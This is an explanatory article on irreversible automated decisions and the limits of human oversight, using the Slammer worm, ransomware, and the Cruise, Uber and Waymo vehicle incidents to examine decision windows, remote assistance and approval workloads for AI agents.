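# Irreversible automated decisions in transport and cybersecurity: where human oversight is removed and what has failed

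## What is an irreversible automated decision, and why is human review removed?

An automated decision is an action that a machine selects and carries out without waiting for a person's approval. Cars, aircraft, security software and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a database) all make such decisions. Most of these decisions matter little because someone can correct a mistake afterwards, but a smaller number have effects that cannot be undone, such as a car hitting someone or the permanent loss of data.

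Automatic emergency braking is a familiar example. Cameras and radar track the vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and a computer estimates whether a crash is imminent. If it is, the system warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, requires this equipment on future light vehicles. It also requires the system to add force when the driver brakes too gently. An unnecessary stop on an empty road delays the car by a second or two, but with a truck close behind it may cause a collision that releasing the brake cannot undo.

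In the second example, security software detects a program on a company's server encrypting one file after another, like ransomware, which is malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. The security software disconnects the server from the network to keep the infection from spreading, a step called host isolation. If the program was only a scheduled backup, the alarm was a false positive, a harmless event that a detection system treats as a threat. An administrator can reconnect the server in minutes, but it took no customers' orders in the meantime, and some customers will have gone elsewhere.

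A decision is irreversible if nobody who can act in time can undo its effects. The lost orders are closer to a compensable action. Nobody can exactly undo such an action, but the responsible party can make up for the harm at a known, limited cost. Neither term depends on the technology used. A fixed rule written twenty years ago can make an irreversible decision, and so can a neural network.

### What makes an action reversible

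Whether an automated decision is irreversible depends on the kind of action, the time available, and who can carry out the repair.

If a program deletes the wrong file, a backup may make it possible to undo the deletion. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint on AI agents from Two Much Labs in Singapore, sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the party that acted must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes can satisfy the first condition but not the other two.

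A definition that calls an action reversible only if the party that took it can undo it alone is strict. An AI agent without access to the backup system cannot restore a file it deleted, but an on-call engineer can, so the deletion is reversible for the company as long as the engineer finishes before anyone needs the file. If a pharmacist needs the file in ten minutes and restoring it takes an hour, the backup does not help the waiting patient. Restoring a file can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let a second writer add to test files after an agent had edited them, then restored the saved copies, which brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work.

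Deleting the same file without a backup is irreversible, unless the owner can rebuild the contents from other records at a bearable cost. Attackers exploit this difference. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual survey of break-ins published by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes ransomware groups that delete backups from cloud storage before they make their demand, which leaves the victim to pay or rebuild. Deleting the backups makes the victim's files irrecoverable before anyone has touched the files.

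A backup cannot undo the publication of a secret, because the original is still intact and the harm is that other people now know it. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, which keeps the damage small if nobody has used it yet, but a medical record cannot be replaced. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents working with reduced supervision, draws on cases like this to recommend that designers describe "undo" by its consequences rather than by the command that ran. Reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a software release that contained it, and cancelling an agent's task does not recall data that the agent has already copied elsewhere.

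Injury to a person is at the irreversible end of the range. It is not compensable in the sense above, even though courts award damages and insurers pay them. The payment does not restore a crushed leg, and nobody knows the cost in advance.

Whether an action can be reversed is a separate question from how much harm it does. A message sent to the wrong colleague is irreversible but usually trivial. Engineers may fully repair a network outage by evening, but it may have killed people at noon. Waghmare and Sufi, who sort agents' actions into five formal classes, keep reversibility separate from severity for this reason, and warn that a compensable action can hurt people before the compensation arrives.

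### Who can stop the action

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes the three usual forms of human oversight in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With no human in or on the loop, the system runs within limits that people set beforehand.

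An automated system with a person in the loop takes no action if that person doesn't respond, while a system with a person on the loop goes ahead. A security team can switch between the two by changing one setting in its host isolation software. That setting determines whether the software isolates a suspect server at three in the morning if nobody responds.

Sharma and Pursiainen would keep a human in the loop for decisions with serious consequences, such as reconfiguring a network after an outage, and a human on the loop for steady operation. They accept full automation where people are too slow, as in a power grid that must rebalance its load within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures. Even then, they require built-in safeguards that do not depend on how quickly a person reacts. They also describe a human in command, who sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation.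 This person has real control, but may have exercised it months before an accident.

A label of this kind describes a person's position relative to the system, but the person may still be unable to intervene. An operator with formal responsibility may lack the time, information or authority to act. A warning may sound only half a second before impact. An analyst may be asked to approve the isolation of a server identified only by a number, without being told that it runs the hospital's admissions desk. A night technician may see an intruder but have to phone a manager before disconnecting anything that customers use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, treats oversight as meaningful only if people can monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary.

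The driverless taxi operator Waymo employs people to provide remote assistance, which means sending advice or answers to a vehicle from a distance without steering or braking it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not monitor the cars continuously. They respond when a car sends a question, and the driving system may use or reject their advice. They therefore cannot catch a mistake that the car has not flagged, or make the car follow their advice when it has flagged one. Waymo is open about this and does not call them drivers, but an outsider could easily mistake them for a human check on each manoeuvre.

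The timing of oversight also matters. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between review after the fact, intervention while an action is under way, and continuous monitoring of the whole system. Review after the fact can improve later decisions but comes too late to stop an irreversible action, so the paper calls for real-time measures such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step.

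### When there is no time to ask

Designers leave human review out of irreversible actions when the decision window is shorter than the review time, when there are too many decisions for the staff to review, or when review costs more than the operator will pay. The decision window runs from when a system could first act to when acting no longer helps. Review time is how long a competent person needs to notice, understand and answer a request for a decision. If review takes longer than the window, waiting for approval has the same effect as deciding not to act.

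Waymo gives the median one-way delay between its cars and its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, not counting the time the person needs to think. At 30 mph, a car travels 6.7 metres in half a second. The Office of Senator Markey also asked seven American operators to disclose their delays in February 2026.

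Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of the car. With hard braking on a dry road, at an assumed 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 12.8 metres. The car covers the remaining 7.2 metres in 0.53 seconds, which is the decision window. A half-second round trip leaves the remote person 0.03 seconds to look at the picture, recognise a pedestrian and reply. The real window is even shorter, because this calculation ignores the time the car's own sensors need and the delay before the brakes take effect.

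Whether there is time for human review depends on distance and speed. If a person takes one and a half seconds to see, understand and answer, the total review time is two seconds. At 30 mph, the car can wait for the answer and still stop if the pedestrian appears at least 40 metres away. At 60 mph, it needs about 105 metres, because it travels twice as far during the review and takes four times the distance to brake. Human review is therefore reasonable when a stationary car needs help with a closed road, but not when a moving car may need to brake for a child.

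A driver in the seat has no network delay but, by the same comparison, is often still too slow. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths, and aimed its automatic braking rule at crashes in which drivers brake too little or not at all. The agency forecasts that the rule will save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 non-fatal injuries a year. For equipment already on the road, it cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that automatic braking halves front-to-rear crashes.

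In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer spread through computer networks by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone opening a file. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, infections would grow more than a hundredfold while an administrator spent one minute reading an alert.

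The worm's growth slowed only because its traffic overloaded the networks. The same team's *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) explains its speed in more detail. Earlier worms had opened a connection to each target and waited for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its bandwidth allowed. Within about three minutes the worm was probing more than 55 million addresses a second, and within ten it had infected at least 75,000 machines, over 90 percent of those vulnerable. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures.

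Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards. The blocks relieved the congestion, but even the earliest came long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, so there had been time for human judgement in the months before the attack.

Slammer was a worm that spread without an operator. Most intrusions today involve people who move through a network step by step, but they have become fast too. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to other machines in the same network, and 27 seconds in the fastest case it observed. In one intrusion, data was leaving the victim's network within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it has an interest in reporting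 fast attacks, but Kutscher also reports a speed-up. Where one criminal group broke in and handed its access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this division of labour appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations. The hand-off time fell to 22 seconds largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so a hand-off does not mean that damage has been done. Across all of Mandiant's cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days. Some intrusions therefore move too fast for human approval, but others do not. An average of 29 minutes is enough for an alert analyst who is already at a desk and has the authority to act, but not for one who is asleep, so the feasibility of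 human approval also depends on staffing.

### When there are too many decisions, or review costs too much

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars. If staff had to supervise all of the driving, each would be responsible for an average of about 340 miles every hour. No one could approve every lane change over that distance, let alone every use of the brakes, even with an instant connection. This staffing level works only because the cars rarely send requests for help.

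AI agents create the same pressure in offices. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack and counted how often a cautious approval rule would have interrupted them. The rule let agents read freely but required approval before most actions they could not exactly reverse. It produced 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would face nearly 16,000 requests, and reviewing them at one minute each would fill 33 eight-hour shifts. The recordings come from benchmark tests with a single older model, so the rate in a real office could differ considerably. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that agents now direct other agents, which increases the number of requests without adding people to review them.

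*AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that a bottleneck in human review also gives organisations a reason to narrow the scope of oversight. It proposes software that traces which of an agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval, holds those, and carries on with the rest. Once the person answers, the software checks the held steps against current conditions before running them. This reduces how much work is held up by waiting, but not the number of approval requests.

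Of the reasons for removing human review, cost is the one operators have the most room to change. Watching each of Waymo's 3,000 cars around the clock, with one person per car, would take about 12,600 employees working forty-hour weeks. The real number would be lower because not every car is on the road at once, but a taxi service that pays someone to watch each vehicle saves little by removing the driver. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that the cost of overseeing autonomous software agents can undermine their main attraction, which is that they work without supervision.

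Cost is therefore a different kind of reason from speed. A company can pay for a second analyst on the night shift, but no amount of money would give a remote person time to brake for the pedestrian at 20 metres. When a company says its security software must act alone because attackers are fast, it is fair to ask how much time a person would have to respond in that case, and what it would cost to have someone on duty.

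### Why waiting is also a decision

Asking a human before acting can be unsafe, because harm can occur while the system waits. Sharma and Pursiainen list failures to act alongside wrong actions among the central vulnerabilities of automated infrastructure, and both opening examples support this. A car that does not brake continues at 13.4 metres a second. An intruder who has not been contained goes on copying files and may reach the backups, making a recoverable attack irrecoverable.

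Stopping can also cause irreversible harm. A driverless car that cannot continue safely enters a stopped or parked state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The risk is low on a wide shoulder, but in a narrow street the stopped car can block an ambulance behind it, and the delay to the patient is as irreversible as a collision.

Automatic brakes can also engage when they should not. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that the brakes had engaged with no obstacle present, sometimes stopping the truck completely in its lane. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, also in Land Line, recounts one driver's experience on a snowy Michigan highway, where a false activation made her truck jackknife. The 2024 rule does not cover heavy trucks, and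 complaints do not show how often false activations occur. But NHTSA took the problem seriously enough to include tests for false activation in its standard for cars. In November 2026 it proposed moving the compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Carmakers, who are challenging the rule in court, argue that without substantial changes it would make cars brake unpredictably.

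The Slammer worm shows how much the balance can depend on luck. Administrators could block it with little disruption because it used a network port, a numbered channel for one kind of traffic, that carried little else of importance. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, if the worm had attacked the port for web pages or for looking up internet addresses, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

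A designer who sets the threshold for automatic action is weighing these two errors, even if only implicitly. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm of ignoring a real attack and F the harm of isolating a healthy server. Isolation does less expected harm than inaction when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F ÷ (F + H). If a missed attack does 49 times as much harm as a needless isolation, the threshold is 2 percent, and software acting on alarms exactly at that threshold will isolate 49 healthy servers for every infected one. This is defensible if someone can reconnect the healthy servers within minutes, but not if one of them carries alarms from an intensive-care ward and the designer gave it the same F as the rest.

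## What went wrong when road vehicles acted before a human could?

Self-driving cars have failed both by acting too soon and by acting too late. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove on when it should have stayed still. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car delayed braking because its designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Both cars recorded what their sensors detected and how their software responded, so investigators could reconstruct the crashes to within fractions of a second.

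### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, just before Market Street. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next in a technical analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Cruise hired Exponent, supplied the data and blacked out parts of the published version, but the remaining timeline is detailed enough to check the conclusions against it.

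When the light turned green, both cars pulled away. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds and paused in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof, came off 1.7 seconds later and landed in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

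The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Its sensors had first detected her more than half a minute earlier, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other, so the car continued at about 17.6 mph after the Nissan hit her and then sped up slightly. She landed about 6.6 metres ahead of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then the software was recognising her only intermittently. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before contact, in response to an obstacle the software could not identify, and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

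Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started to brake the instant she landed, but concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, however, Koopman (2024), a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have treated both the pedestrian stranded in the next lane and the collision a few feet away as warnings. He adds that the car may have broken California's traffic rules by speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. The software sped up because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

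By Exponent's own numbers, the comparison with a human driver is closer than its conclusion suggests. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her would therefore have started braking between 0.9 seconds before the second impact and 0.1 seconds after it. Braking had to start at least 0.78 seconds before that impact to prevent it, so only the quickest drivers would have stopped in time. Software that responded to the Nissan's impact within half a second would have had about 1.6 seconds to spare.

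The car's front left wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began driving towards the side of the road with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet. It came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

### Why a rule for reaching safety caused a second injury

Cruise had programmed its cars either to stay where they were after a collision or to pull over. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car was struck and how severe the impact seemed. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving vehicles, because a car that stops in a live lane blocks the road and another vehicle may run into it.

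In San Francisco, the car pulled over because its software got the location of the impact wrong. The software estimated the location from the last known positions of nearby objects, which came mainly from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the milder response for that type of collision.

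One more check might still have kept the car in place. The car did not need to pull over if it was already in the outermost lane, which it was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car had further to go.

According to Exponent, the software's trouble identifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect its decision to move, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. But it did not have her position. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it never established that someone was under the car.

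The car stopped after 20 feet, but not because of her. One rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the software interpreted the mismatch as a mechanical fault. The programmed manoeuvre could have covered as much as 100 feet, according to Luu's detailed notes on the investigation that the law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out for Cruise.

The pull-over rule accounted for the danger from traffic but relied on the space around and beneath the car being clear. That space is usually clear after a breakdown, but this is much less likely after a collision, which can throw people into places the sensors cannot see. Koopman notes that "minimal risk condition" is a misleading name. The engineering standard that defines it requires only a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash, not the lowest overall risk.

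The car needed to locate the woman before it could move safely, but it already had enough information to stay still. It had recorded that it had just hit something that might be a person and that it had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. Koopman recommends that an automated car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the woman. If the car had waited ten seconds, they could have seen or heard enough to tell it to stay.

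A car that stays put can block traffic and emergency crews. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for this, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. But dragging a trapped person is far worse than blocking a lane. If it is a thousand times worse than blocking one for a few minutes, moving does less expected harm only when the chance that someone is under the car is below about one in a thousand. A car that has just run over an unidentified object cannot be that sure nobody is there. The answer could be different on a railway crossing, where staying put might kill the passengers.

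Exponent accepted that the software did worse than a person would have at this point. It concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving software, all of which had the defect. It says the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path, and that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA had been investigating the wider question of whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed that investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It did not rule on whether the car should have slowed sooner.

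California's motor vehicle department had already suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to deceive. Staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials, sometimes over a faulty connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

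### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber was using the car to test its automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash.

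At that moment the car was roughly 100 metres from her and travelling at about 45 mph. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 29 metres. The sensors had detected her, but the software failed to predict where she was going.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. If it classified something in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally predicted that the object would continue along the lane, and it could make the same prediction for a bicycle. It treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

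Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Without them, the software relied on its assumptions about the latest label, so it could predict at one moment that she would travel along the road and at another that she would stand still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changed.

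With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. It still did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second delay called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and searched for a path around it, while the operator had a chance to take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently.

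After the delay, the car braked as hard as its software allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

In Tempe, the delay took up one of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and at that speed it travels only 3.5 metres in the remaining 0.2 seconds.

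A simple calculation shows how much this policy may have increased the impact speed. If the car was travelling at a constant 39 mph when the system recognised the emergency, about 21 metres from Herzberg, full braking at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed it to about 7 mph by the time it reached her. That figure is optimistic, because real brakes take time to respond. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the impact speed would have been about 30 mph. Uber's rule did not take into account that braking could make a collision less severe even when it could not prevent one.

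The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever the test system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said it could not at the time build its system on top of Volvo's, which was meant for a human driver. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber later made the Volvo functions available during automated driving, so the conflict between the two systems could evidently be solved.

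With the factory automatic braking off and its own suppressed, Uber relied on the operator to brake or steer. Its procedures required her to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

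The agency said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber also lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works without help. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but the company rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

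Nobody intervened because the operator was distracted, but the system's design had made her the main safeguard in an emergency. Her job was mostly to watch a car drive itself, and the software did not give her the one signal that might have made her look up sooner. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have planned for it.

Fortune reports that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This supports the view that the sensors had provided enough information, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different emergency, because it is Uber's own account and the company already knew the details of the crash.

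### Handing control to a driver in the last seconds

Uber's test car relied on a professional operator to step in, and many ordinary cars rely on their drivers in the same way. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. If the system reaches its limits, it may hand control back to the driver, who must then notice the alert, find the hazard and choose a response in the time left.

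According to research that Exponent cites, most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead in a fairly simple situation, and usually take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. These times are for people who are already driving. Someone who has stopped following the road will generally need longer.

At 70 mph, a driver who responds in two seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 130 metres to stop. For the driver to stop in time, an alert must come more than four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If it comes one second before, the car will cover the remaining 31 metres before the driver brakes. In Tempe, even an alert at the start of the suppression period would have left the operator only 1.2 seconds.

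A handover this late puts the driver formally in control without giving them a real chance to act. If investigators record only whether the system was on at impact, they may attribute the crash to a driver who had control for half a second. To judge who could have prevented the crash, they also need to know when the system first detected the hazard and when it alerted the driver.

A car can both alert the driver and brake, as ordinary automatic emergency braking does. Uber's action suppression withheld both the alert and the braking.

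### A faster response in Santa Monica

Automatic action can also reduce an injury, as it may have done when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, the driverless car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was travelling at 17 mph along the next street. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue on the opposite side and ran into the road through the gap in front of that car. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right side. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

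Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit her. The company also says, based on its computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph, so if both figures are right, the automatic braking probably spared her a worse injury.

The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver, not from a measurement. If the modelled human and the Waymo car both brake from 17 mph at 7 metres per second squared, the whole difference between 14 mph and 6 mph comes from the car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. A modest change in the model's assumed reaction time would therefore remove much of the car's advantage, or increase it.

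The comparison also leaves out the driver's choice of speed. If the imaginary driver was approaching at the same 17 mph, another driver with the same reaction time, approaching at 12 mph, would have stopped before the point of impact, provided that the reaction took at least a third of a second. A person who saw a row of cars letting children out beside a school might well have slowed down that much. Waymo's claim about how well its car responded to the emergency therefore does not settle whether the car should have been going more slowly beforehand.

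NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a federal investigation, opened on 28 January, that centres on whether the car was cautious enough given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. Investigators also planned to examine whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits in and around school zones. The posted limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation. As of 3 March 2026, it had not determined a probable cause and said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation.

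NHTSA is also examining what the Waymo did after the impact, which differed clearly from what the Cruise car did. The Waymo stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency number and only later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. By then the girl had walked clear and a person had seen the situation. The stationary car briefly obstructed a residential street.

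### How often do these crashes happen?

More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year. When Cruise released the investigation's findings, it cited this figure as its reason for developing driverless cars. In the San Francisco crash, a human driver hit the pedestrian first and braked only after the impact. Automated cars could save lives overall if they prevent enough such crashes, even if they sometimes fail in ways a person would not.

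Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, with about one death for every 75 million miles. An operator would need about 225 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its automated fleet has a lower death rate. At four million miles a week, the rate Waymo's fleet drove in February 2026, that would take more than a year. Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national figure includes motorways and country roads that a city taxi may never use.

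Injuries are more common than deaths and so provide evidence sooner, but the count depends on who compiles it. Quinn Emanuel, relying on a statement by Cruise, described the October 2023 crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in every 0.9 million miles to one in every 200 million. NHTSA later listed five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, drawn from incidents Cruise had identified, and three of them caused injuries. The two counts may cover different vehicles or periods. Neither includes a matching figure for human drivers on the same streets, so they cannot show whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

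In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise also estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the defect once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate came from a review of past driving and from simulations, and its tenfold range reflects how little evidence there was. Either distance would take a single motorist many lifetimes to drive, but a fleet covering four million miles a week would have another such collision every two and a half weeks to six months.

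## How well do remote human helpers correct driverless cars?

Every company that runs driverless cars on American roads relies on remote workers to answer queries from the cars. This suits a car that has already stopped and can wait, like the Waymo in Santa Monica after its crash. But it failed in Austin, where an agent gave a car the wrong answer, and in San Francisco, where many cars needed help at once.

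### How remote assistance works

A car requests remote assistance when its driving system cannot proceed or its confidence in how to proceed is low, for example at a closed road, a traffic light that is out, or a bus whose signals it cannot interpret. An agent in an operations centre looks at pictures from the car, sometimes with sound, and sends back an answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on replies from seven companies and describes these answers as guidance, approvals or clarifications. The car still does the driving, so if an agent permits it to cross a junction where the lights are out, it must still find a gap in the traffic itself.

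In remote driving, by contrast, the remote operator controls the car directly. Tesla told the senator's office that its agents can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. The office cites research suggesting that a connection delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research has identified a similar limit for remote assistance.

The speed limit matters because the car keeps moving during the delay. Suppose a remote driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the signal's round trip takes half a second and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 10 mph, the car travels about 10 metres after a hazard appears before stopping, compared with 8 metres for a driver in the seat who reacts as quickly. At 40 mph, the signal delay would add 9 metres instead of 2. The half-second is an assumption, because Tesla gave the office no figures for its delays.

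Delays at the companies that did answer vary widely. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds in one direction, but 500 in the worst case. Motional's pictures take 300 milliseconds to reach the agent, and the agent's answer takes 80 to return. Waymo reported averages of 150 and 250 milliseconds.

A difference of a tenth of a second hardly matters for a stationary car. The wait for a free agent and the agents' error rate matter much more, but the Senate report has no figures for either. All seven companies also refused to say how often their cars request help.

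Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Half of its remote assistance workforce is in the Philippines, and Waymo requires these agents to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. The senator's office treats both the distance and the licences as safety risks. When a car is standing still, the licences are the more serious concern, because an agent may have to apply an American traffic rule that does not exist in the Philippines. But the office does not show that overseas agents make more mistakes.

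The companies' main defence is that a wrong answer should do no harm, because the car would ignore dangerous advice. This is credible if the car has good evidence of its own. If an agent tells it to drive on while a pedestrian is in front of it, the sensors detect the pedestrian and the car can reject the instruction. But a car often requests help because its own evidence is inconclusive. If the software cannot tell whether a bus's signals are on, it has little to check the agent's answer against.

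### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

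An empty Waymo car approaching the bus from the opposite direction, in the left-hand eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane between the two vehicles. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed on the Waymo's right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo did the same. There was no crash.

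Before the remote agent replied, the software had correctly stopped the car and kept it there while four human drivers broke the law around it. The agent's reply overrode that decision. If Waymo had employed no remote agents and the car had waited for the bus to leave, it would have committed no violation.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether a slow connection had left the agent with an outdated picture or whether the agent lacked an American licence, but both seem unlikely. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would also have shown them. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo excuses only overseas staff from holding an American licence.

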